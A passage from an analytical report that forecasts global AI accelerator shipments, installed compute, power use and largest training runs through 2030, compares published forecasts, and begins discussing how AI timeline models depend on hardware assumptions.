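The factor of 1.2 scores best, but its range barely contains the outcome, so one result isn't enough to justify adopting it. It also helps to score a simple forecast, such as last year's shipments multiplied by the recent growth rate, because a detailed roadmap model is worth the work only if it scores better.

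Forecasters should be careful about scoring a model against data they used to adjust it. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its Nvidia prices, the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments rose above Nvidia's disclosed total, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly. That was a sensible use of the disclosure, but the model's later agreement with that total doesn't test its accuracy.

It takes many forecasts to judge calibration. A forecaster whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated will still miss at least two outcomes in ten about a quarter of the time, if the errors are independent. Errors in compute forecasts share many causes, so misses will tend to occur together, and ten forecasts that all depend on the same HBM supply are closer to one test than to ten.

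## A forecast to 2030, worked through and compared with published ones

The first input is the number of accelerators the world already has. The two best-known figures both come from Epoch AI, which reported more than 15 million H100e in January 2026 and, in May, put total sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Most of the difference comes from the cut-off date. The sales table behind the January figure ends with Nvidia's October quarter and Broadcom's early-November one, so Epoch AI marks the last quarter of 2025 as incomplete. Compared with the full-quarter figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the table is missing about 3.1 million H100e, 2.2 million of them Nvidia's. Revisions and rounding presumably explain the rest.

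The better starting point is therefore 20 million H100e sold, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and expected it to grow two- to threefold in 2026. The bottom-up estimate of 30 million H100e shipped in 2026 would bring the total sold to 50 million, which is within that range. The estimate also fits the recent trend, since makers shipped 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and if shipments grow 2.5-fold a year from there, they will total 33 million in 2026.

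### Why the trend can't simply continue

The quickest forecast extends a past growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dean's rate for the stock is 2.25. Five years of growth from the January figure gives:

15 million × 3.3⁵ = 5.9 billion H100e

15 million × 2.25⁵ = 0.87 billion H100e

Starting from 20 million would raise both by a third. The 90% interval on the annual growth factor of 3.3 runs from 2.7 to 4.1, which gives 2.2 to 17 billion H100e by 2030. That interval measures how well a line fits past sales, not whether the trend will continue.

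Power rules out the higher figure. If efficiency improves 1.25-fold a year after 2028, a chip sold in 2030 will need about 0.37 kilowatts per H100e, including its share of the building's power use. Even if every chip were that efficient, 5.9 billion H100e would need about 2,150 gigawatts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. That implies average global demand of about 3,600 gigawatts, and AI would need capacity equal to 60% of it.

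The lower figure, 0.87 billion H100e, is harder to dismiss. On the same generous assumption, it needs about 320 gigawatts, and a realistic mix of older and newer chips would need more than 400. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours corresponds to about 155 gigawatts of capacity for data centers of every kind, if they run at 70% of their maximum. So growth of 2.25 times a year needs at least twice the power the IEA expects, which is a lot but not physically implausible.

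Calculating from spending gives a similar result. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, shipments can grow 3.3-fold a year only if spending grows 2.4-fold. Spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would then become about $36 trillion in 2030, a third of today's world output. If shipments grew 2.25-fold a year instead, spending would reach almost $8 trillion.

The historical rate was possible because AI spending started small. It also includes a one-time jump. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 before settling at about 70% growth a year. With spending growing 70% and chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. Any forecast that stays above that rate for long needs an explanation of who would fund the extra spending.

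### The inputs

The worked forecast uses chip supply for 2026 and 2027, when makers' guidance and orders are informative. From 2028 it uses the lower of makers' plans and what capital spending can buy. The central inputs are:

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million H100e, 16 million running | Sourced: Epoch AI |
| Nvidia packages, 2026 and 2027 | 5.5 and 7 million | Derived from Nvidia's revenue guidance and estimates of chip supply |
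| Rubin, FP8 | 8.8 H100e | Sourced: Nvidia |
| Feynman, per Rubin-sized amount of silicon | 17.6 H100e | Assumed: twice Rubin |
| Feynman's share of Nvidia's packages | none in 2028, half in 2029, 90% in 2030 | Assumed, with a short delay |
| Custom chips from Broadcom, 2026 and 2027 | 8 and 16 million H100e | Derived from Broadcom's revenue and guidance |
| Capital spending | $1 trillion in 2026, $1.5 trillion in 2027, then $0.2 trillion more each year | 2026 derived from IEA figures, the rest assumed |
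| Capital cost per H100e | $19,000 in 2028, then falling by a factor of 1.35 a year | Derived from Morgan Stanley's rack price; building cost and decline assumed |
| Power per new H100e | 0.93 kW in 2026, 0.63 in 2027, 0.57 in 2028, then falling by a factor of 1.25 a year | Derived from rated power; decline assumed |
| Delay from sale to operation | one quarter | Sourced: Epoch AI's median |
| Retirements | 5% of the stock a year | Assumed |

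Nearly every input for 2029 and 2030 is an assumption. The roadmap contributes Feynman's date and very little else.

Spending becomes the limit in 2028. Nvidia's supply path of 8 million packages and Broadcom's forecast of $230 billion in AI revenue would together provide about 100 million H100e that year, not counting AMD, Amazon and Huawei. But $1.7 trillion in spending buys only about 90 million H100e in total, so this forecast reduces Nvidia to 7 million packages and Broadcom's customers to 22 million H100e. The split between the two cuts is a guess, but it doesn't affect the total.

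### Shipments by maker

Each cell gives millions of packages multiplied by H100e per package. Nvidia's packages are again Rubin-sized.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.5 × 3.3 | 7.0 × 7.4 | 7.0 × 8.8 | 7.2 × 13.2 | 8.3 × 16.7 |
| Broadcom's customers | 3.3 × 2.4 | 5.5 × 2.9 | 6.9 × 3.2 | 7.0 × 4.3 | 7.6 × 5.8 |
| AMD | 0.4 × 5 | 0.35 × 10 | 0.35 × 10 | 0.4 × 13.5 | 0.5 × 18 |
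| Amazon | 1.4 × 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.3 | 0.5 × 3.8 | 0.8 × 3.8 | 1.4 × 3.8 |
| Huawei | 0.8 × 0.7 | 1.0 × 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.0 × 1.5 | 1.0 × 2.0 |
| Total, millions of H100e | 30 | 74 | 90 | 135 | 200 |

The last three makers' rows are the least reliable, and the split among them serves mainly to make the total add up. These three makers provide less than a tenth of the compute from 2027 on, so even large errors in their rows change the world figure only slightly.

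The compute shipped each year rises 2.5-fold in 2027, then by about a fifth in 2028, after the switch to Rubin. It grows by about half in both 2029 and 2030, almost entirely because Feynman makes each package faster. A smooth curve through the end points would miss the slowdown in 2028.

### Installed compute and power

The low and high cases each change several inputs together. In the low case, capital spending stays at $1 trillion per year, FLOP per dollar improves 1.2-fold per year after 2028, and efficiency improves 1.1-fold. Installation takes two quarters, and owners retire 10% of the stock each year. In the high case, spending grows 70% in 2027 and 30% per year after that, FLOP per dollar improves 1.5-fold per year after 2028, and efficiency improves 1.4-fold.

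| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped, low (million H100e) | 25 | 50 | 53 | 63 | 76 |
| Shipped, central | 30 | 74 | 90 | 135 | 200 |
| Shipped, high | 35 | 85 | 116 | 227 | 442 |
| Installed at year end, low (million H100e) | 30 | 62 | 111 | 157 | 210 |
| Installed at year end, central | 39 | 96 | 182 | 293 | 460 |
| Installed at year end, high | 42 | 109 | 216 | 392 | 750 |
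| Power at year end, low (GW) | 38 | 59 | 82 | 95 | 115 |
| Power at year end, central | 50 | 85 | 130 | 175 | 225 |
| Power at year end, high | 52 | 95 | 152 | 214 | 310 |

The low and high cases seem a fair 80% range, though that is a judgment, not a simulation result. As before, combining central values is slightly optimistic, so the true median for 2030 might be a tenth lower. A collapse in lending would put the result below the low case.

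The central stock grows 29-fold in five years, or almost twofold a year on average, but the yearly rate falls from about 2.5 in 2027 to 1.6 in 2030. Shipments in the last two years account for most of the 2030 stock, so assumptions about Feynman and about funding matter more than anything known today. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the central case | Installed at the end of 2030 |
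|---|---|
| None | 460 million H100e |
| Spending stays at $1.5 trillion after 2027 | 385 million |
| Feynman's cost improvement arrives a year late | 390 million |
| Installation takes two quarters | 410 million |
| Owners retire 10% a year | 430 million |

The power requirement is the hardest part of the central case to defend. The central case requires about 200 gigawatts of new AI data centers in five years, while the IEA's projection allows for about 76 gigawatts of new data centers of all kinds. A forecaster who trusts the IEA's figure should forecast less compute than the low case.

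OpenAI's fleet gives a rough check on the conversion from gigawatts to H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 with 1.74 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each (90% interval 0.9 to 1.5). OpenAI's chips were mostly Blackwells, so it makes sense that they needed less than the 1.7 kilowatts assumed for the world's average chip at that date. But 1.1 is slightly below even the 1.15 calculated for a GB200 at the facility level, which suggests that the assumed overheads may be somewhat high. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI calculated the H100e from the gigawatts using chip specifications, but it reports that OpenAI's cloud spending points to a broadly similar amount of compute.

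OpenAI's plans also fit the central forecast. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* reports a 30 GW target, which would be 13% of the central total in gigawatts, compared with OpenAI's share of about 6% at the end of 2025. In the low case it would be 26%, which would require OpenAI to grow very quickly while the rest of the industry stalled.

### Published forecasts in common units

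Most published forecasts for 2030 are in gigawatts. The table converts them to H100e at 0.49 kilowatts each, the average for the central case's fleet in 2030. A forecast with less new hardware would have a less efficient fleet, so the conversion slightly overstates the smaller totals.

| Forecast | GW in 2030 | Million H100e | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 60–90 | 120–180 | AI-focused data centers, inferred from electricity use |
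| Structure Research | 150 | 310 | AI-focused data center capacity |
| McKinsey | 156 | 320 | Demand for AI data center capacity |
| Bain | 200 | 410 | All computing demand |
| Central case | 225 | 460 | Running AI chips, with the whole facility's power |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 draft figure | 300 | 610 | AI compute |
| *AI 2027* | 435 | 890 | AI compute |
| *Europe 2031*, for 2031 | 370 | 760 | AI compute |

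The IEA row is an inference. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. Tripling the roughly 30 gigawatts that existed at the start of 2026 gives 90 gigawatts. But the fleet was much smaller for most of 2025, perhaps 20 gigawatts on average, and tripling that gives 60 gigawatts.

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) has a final figure close to McKinsey's but an oddly low starting one. It puts AI-focused capacity in July 2026 at 2.3 gigawatts, which implies a 66-fold increase by 2030. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts six months earlier, so the 2.3 must cover only a narrow class of site, which the announcement doesn't define. If the 150 gigawatts has the same scope, it isn't a world total. The growth rate is unusable either way, and the 2030 figure deserves little weight.

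McKinsey projects demand for 156 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, with 125 of them added between 2025 and 2030 at a cost of $5.2 trillion. That implies a base of 31 gigawatts, close to the supply-side estimate for the start of 2026. But McKinsey's *Data center demands* gives 44 gigawatts for AI in 2025, so the company's two base figures differ by 40% even though its totals for 2030 agree. McKinsey's projection is lower than the central case mostly because it assumes less spending. Spending in the central case totals $8.2 trillion over five years. At McKinsey's cost of about $42 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for nearly 200 gigawatts of new capacity, but the central case's shipments need 260. Rubin explains part of the difference in cost per gigawatt, since it costs about $33 billion per gigawatt at Morgan Stanley's prices.

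Bain forecasts that global demand for computing will reach 200 gigawatts by 2030, half of it in the United States. That figure covers all computing. If AI accounted for 70% of it, as in McKinsey's forecast, AI demand would be about 140 gigawatts, and three of the four industry forecasts would fall between 140 and 156 gigawatts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three forecasts start from what customers will want or what developers have planned, and Nvidia and Broadcom raised their own guidance sharply during 2026.

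The 435 gigawatts for *AI 2027* comes from *Europe 2031*, which attributes it to the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario. Dean's table ends in 2027, at 62 gigawatts. To reach 435 by 2030, the total would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year. That is hard to reconcile with Dean's expectation that wafer shortages would slow growth in chip production to a factor of 1.25 a year after 2027. If yearly additions grew at that rate from Dean's 33 gigawatts in 2027, the total for 2030 would be about 220 gigawatts, very close to the central case. Reaching 435 gigawatts would require chip factories to expand much faster or chips to use far more power per unit of silicon.

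The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast. A May 2026 draft of *Europe 2031* gives the group's newer estimate as 300 gigawatts by 2030 and extends it to 373 in 2031. The final version, published in June, keeps the 2031 figure but omits the 2030 one and says only that the group forecasts slower growth in forthcoming work. The 300 is therefore best cited as a draft figure.

That forthcoming work appeared in July as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because its compute totals assume this deliberate slowdown, they don't belong in a table of forecasts, even though they are recent.

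### The lithography limit

In *Europe 2031*, growth in AI compute slows from 3.4 times a year historically to 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on advanced chips. Building on an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, *Europe 2031* assumes about 700 machines by 2031. They could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards if they made only AI chips, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if half their output went to AI chips.

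The scenario compares that half with its total of 373 gigawatts, but about 30 gigawatts of that existed before 2026. The new chips come to about 343 gigawatts, or 39% to 44% of what the machines could make. AI's share of advanced wafers was about 12% in 2025, so its average share over six years would have to be more than three times that, with AI companies outbidding phone and PC makers.

Lithography therefore makes it gradually harder to produce more AI chips, rather than setting a fixed limit. Spread evenly over six years, the machines could make 130 to 145 gigawatts of chips a year. The central case needs about 73 gigawatts in 2030, or about half of an average year's output. The high case needs 129, which would take most of the world's EUV capacity even after allowing for the extra machines in place by then. Shipments in 2030 therefore couldn't go much above the high case, however much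 buyers were willing to spend.

Lithography limits how much silicon can be made, so gigawatts are an awkward unit for this limit. A chip that draws more power per square millimeter raises the limit in gigawatts without requiring another lithography machine. Computation can also grow faster than gigawatts. If efficiency improves 1.25-fold a year, *Europe 2031*'s final growth rate of 1.25-fold a year in gigawatts would be about 1.56-fold in H100e.

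### Checking the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some of the forecasts in *AI 2027* can now be compared with events, and their accuracy varies a good deal with the unit of measurement. The 2026 estimates below include projections for the last weeks of the year.

| | *AI 2027* for 2025 | Estimate | *AI 2027* for 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (million H100e) | 18 | 20 sold, 12–16 running | 40 | 50 sold, 39 running |
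| AI data center power (GW) | 15 | about 30 | 29 | about 50 |
| AI data center spending | $400 billion | about $560 billion | $600 billion | about $1 trillion |

Dean's compute figures have held up very well for a forecast made in April 2025. They look slightly low in TPP, the unit Dean uses, because TPP counts the B300's extra FP4 speed. Measuring the roughly 940,000 B300s sold through October 2025 in TPP adds about 1.2 million H100e to the 2025 total.

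Dean's power and spending forecasts were much too low. The world's compute roughly matched the forecast, but it took almost twice as much power and well over a third more money than predicted. The spending comparison is loose because the estimates scale up the largest companies' total capital spending, some of which has nothing to do with AI. Judging *AI 2027* by gigawatts alone would wrongly suggest that compute had grown almost twice as fast as predicted.

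The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), similarly finds that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. It puts overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, and weighting all 15 equally, instead of averaging by category, raises the mean pace to 75%.

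*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside review of 53 predictions posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, concludes instead that compute scale-ups have mostly slipped. The two assessments may cover different things, because "scale-ups" could mean individual training runs or clusters, which can fall behind while total sales stay on schedule. The sales data support the group's own grading of its forecast for the world's stock of chips.

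The forecast in *Europe 2031* may be a little high for its first year. If its current growth rate of 2.2 times a year applies to gigawatts, capacity rises from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 66 by the end. This report's central case has about 50 gigawatts running by then, or just under 60 including chips awaiting installation.

Nvidia's order book was a conservative guide to its revenue through 2026. In November 2025 the company said it expected $0.5 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue through the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA AI Infrastructure Buildout Accelerates*. Its data center revenue for 2025 and 2026 is now heading for about $583 billion. Subtracting roughly $25 billion for Hopper chips sold in 2025 leaves about $560 billion, 12% more than the November 2025 figure. Some of the excess reflects higher prices, so the number of chips probably beat expectations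 by less than 12%.

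## From installed compute to the largest training runs

In the central case, the world has 182 million H100e running at the end of 2028, but nobody will train one model on all of it. Many companies share those chips, each company needs much of its compute for customers and experiments, and a training run lasts only part of a year. The size of a run is the product of five factors:

training FLOP = installed compute × developer's share × part given to the run × utilization × duration

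### How much compute one developer has

Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then running.

| | H100e in use | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
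| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The rest serves smaller developers, cloud customers and systems that select ads and posts. For example, Google owned about 5 million H100e, but its finance chief said the cloud business accounted for about half of the company's machine learning compute.

The leading AI developers' compute is growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Epoch AI illustrates the effect by supposing that the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and that these growth rates continue. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

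OpenAI's own plans imply a smaller rise. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12, its share of the central case's power would rise from 6% to 14% in two years. Its 30-gigawatt target for 2030 implies about the same share. (OpenAI's share of H100e was higher than its share of power in 2025, partly because its chips were newer than average.) Anthropic may reach a similar size. 22V Research (2026) took Broadcom's September investor call to mean that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

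Such plans go out of date quickly. *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* (Muppidi) describes projections in which OpenAI would spend about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028, and Anthropic less than a third as much. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic has since committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, though some of the contracts last up to 20 years. A single rental can also change the shares. In May 2026 Anthropic rented SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 site, which has about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

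### How much of it goes into one run

Developers rarely disclose what share of their chips a training run uses, but a few runs from 2024 and 2025 allow a rough estimate. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the chip counts for the first two runs, and the fleet sizes come from Epoch AI.

| Model | H100s in the run | Developer's H100e, end of 2024 | Part of the fleet |
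|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | about 100,000 | 203,000 | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | about 100,000 | 386,000 | 26% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 32,000 | 248,000 | 13% |

Spending gives a second estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The OpenAI figure fits the table well, since renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each for three and a half months would cost about $500 million.

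Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Developers have good reason to spend so much on experiments first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that a developer has to be sure of its algorithm before committing to a large run.

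The split between R&D and inference varies by company. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. R&D therefore still takes most of Anthropic's compute spending, despite rapid revenue growth. If a tenth of that R&D spending went to final training runs, they would take about 7% of the whole bill, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024.

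Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, makes it harder to predict what share of compute will go to a single run. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it had found better returns in reinforcement learning and had not yet scaled it up. Its spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which expects OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A discussion titled *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, probably used reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining, the initial training on text.

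That shift also lowers utilization, because models spend much of their reinforcement learning time generating text. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of the 16-bit peak on H800s, and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a run that splits its chip time equally between the two stages performs about a quarter less computation than one that only pretrains.

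For 2027, Dean projected that the leading company would use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating synthetic data. The training share is consistent with a central estimate of 20% for a single run, although Dean's figure may cover several runs.

### Two runs worked through

This example follows a developer that has 15% of world compute and trains its largest models in mid-2028 and mid-2030. Installed compute is halfway between the central case's year-end totals. The assumed 120-day duration is a little longer than the three and a half months that Nesov assumes for the 2024 runs. The 90% factors for installed compute come from the low and high cases, and the other factors are judgments.

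| | 2028 | 90% factor | 2030 | 90% factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, H100e | 140 million | 1.5 | 375 million | 2.1 |
| Developer's share | 15% | 1.7 | 15% | 2.0 |
| Part given to the run | 20% | 2.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Utilization of FP8 peak | 20% | 1.4 | 20% | 1.4 |
| Duration | 120 days | 1.7 | 120 days | 1.7 |
| Training run, FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 | 4.6 × 10²⁸ | 4.5 |

For 2028, 140 million H100e have a combined FP8 peak of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP/s. The developer has 4.2 × 10²² of that and gives 8.3 × 10²¹ to the run, which delivers 1.7 × 10²¹ at 20% utilization. Over 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds, that comes to 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

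If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the largest training run is about 5 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 1 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The share of compute given to the run is the largest source of uncertainty in both years, accounting for half the variance in 2028 and 37% in 2030. Installed compute accounts for only 10% in 2028 and 24% in 2030. Knowing the world's installed compute exactly would narrow the combined uncertainty factor for 2028 only from 3.7 to 3.4.

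The errors probably offset each other somewhat. A developer with a small fleet can catch up by giving more of it to one run, as xAI did with Grok 3, and a developer that is short of chips can train for longer.

### How much a chip roadmap explains

Epoch AI has broken down the past growth in training compute by cause. Since 2018, training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year among the models that used the most compute when they were released.

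| Cause | Growth per year | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips per run | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |

The last column compares logarithms because the three rates multiply. Their product is 3.6 instead of 4.2 because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. Utilization may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models have an estimate for it.

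A chip roadmap directly informs only the first row, so even a perfect roadmap would have explained only about a quarter of the growth. Shipment forecasts help with the second row, but they cover the total number of chips, not how many a developer will use in one run. Neither source helps with the third row.

Taken together, the first two rows show that the computing power behind the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares that with growth of 2.3-fold a year in the world's stock of Nvidia compute. On those figures, the largest runs have used a roughly constant fraction of the world's compute, and the compute used for training grew faster than the stock mainly because developers trained for longer. A separate fit to 19 models in the same analysis gives 3.2-fold annual growth in computing power, so the fraction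 may have risen too.

### Why growth may slow between 2028 and 2030

Training runs can't keep getting 50% longer every year. Epoch AI projects that if the current trend continues, frontier runs will last a full year by about March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. It considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

The reason is opportunity cost. A developer that wants a model by a fixed date can start early on today's chips and methods, or wait and use better ones for a shorter time. If the compute it can use, including gains from better algorithms, improves by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *T* years achieves an amount proportional to

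*T* × *g*^(−*T*)

This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. The best run length is six months if improvement is 7.4-fold a year, 11 months if it is 3-fold and 17 months if it is 2-fold. Slower progress therefore makes longer runs worthwhile, which would reduce the effect of a slowdown for a while. Competition favors shorter runs, because a company releases nothing from a year-long run until it ends.

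Developers also can't take a growing share of world compute forever. Once the leaders' share stops growing, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, which the economy could not support without a large boost from AI. In the worked example, where every factor except installed compute stays fixed, the largest run grows only 1.6-fold a year from 2028 to 2030.

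Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of individual training systems. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells in 2026 and about 160 times the 16-bit speed, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so larger budgets have to supply the rest. Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. The same trend requires a $140 billion system in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which probably can't happen without much more capable AI. If budgets stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

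Nesov expects training text to run short as well. A very sparse mixture-of-experts model trained on the 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text several times, but Nesov thinks they would probably use much of the compute for other purposes, such as training on video.

The replies mostly accept a slowdown but dispute its size and timing. One commenter expects Nvidia's profit margin to shrink, which could make data centers 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answers that this could happen only once and would save less than three years out of 22. Another commenter uses the same near-term growth rates as Dean but starts from chip production instead of budgets. After the slowdown, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold. That is very close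 to the central case for 2030, which also assumes that spending keeps rising. Developers take time to learn to use larger systems, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not visibly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

Nesov's 2028 figure looks somewhat high given prices since then. He expects a $140 billion system to train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At $19,000 per H100e, including the building, $140 billion would buy 7.4 million H100e. Running at 20% of peak FP8 throughput, they would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three and a half months, and fewer if the developer trained in 16 bits.

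Funding looks easier to find than it did in 2025. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Its commitments include $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. But those sums also pay for inference and experiments and cover several years, so they don't show that anyone will build a $770 billion training system in 2030.

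### The 2024 projection for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and recommended that rate as a baseline, before accounting for bottlenecks. In August that year, after studying the bottlenecks, it projected that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. Power and chip supply were the tightest limits.

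Developers kept to the trend for at least another year. Fourfold annual growth from Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, gives about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model it knows of. Larger runs may well have followed, since the leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

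Training compute would have to grow threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. In the worked example, it grows about 2.5-fold a year and reaches less than a quarter of that figure by the middle of 2030. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the same fleet, the developer would have to give 40% of its compute to one run for about 260 days. That run would need 12 gigawatts, compared with about 6 for the run in the example.

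The 2024 projection of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was an estimate of what would be feasible, and it still holds as one because it is at the top of the example's 90% range. It now looks too high as a central estimate for 2030, unless developers become willing to commit far more of their compute to a single model.

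## How AI timeline models respond to hardware assumptions

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the work of an AI research team. Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows 4-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. A hardware forecast always affects the growth in training compute. In some models it also affects the gain from algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and a shortage slows their work.

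### Models that set a compute requirement

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone would pay for that much. She based the first estimate on comparisons with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. Her median estimate for the date was 2050.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | What followed |
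|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years, or 1.32 times a year | 1.49 times a year from 2023 to 2025, by Epoch AI's measure |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | About $500 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every two to three years | 3.5 to 5 times a year in recent models |

The model's hardware trend was only slightly too slow. Five years of growth at 1.49 times a year instead of 1.32 would have given the model 1.8 times as much compute. Effective compute in the model grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so the error equals roughly eight months of growth. The biological anchors differ by more than ten orders of magnitude in the computation they require, and growing by ten orders of magnitude takes about 25 years at that pace.

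Two later models let hardware progress respond to other developments. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, chips improve faster when companies spend more on chip research, and faster still once AI does some of that research. The model gave a date around 2040. Compute has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, adds the rest of the economy and calculates how much investment in chips would pay off. Its median date is 2034. GATE's recommended spending tends to be far higher than what companies have spent, so a roadmap forecast is a useful check on it.

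A simpler 2023 model by Epoch AI has the most explicit hardware inputs. It multiplies training budgets by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency, and counts AI as transformative when the product exceeds the compute required. FLOP per dollar depends on the trend in top GPU speeds, a fixed price of $5,000 per GPU, and extra gains of up to 250-fold from specialized designs. The model also assumes that a GPU works for three years if speeds rise 30% a year, and for 12 years if they stop rising.

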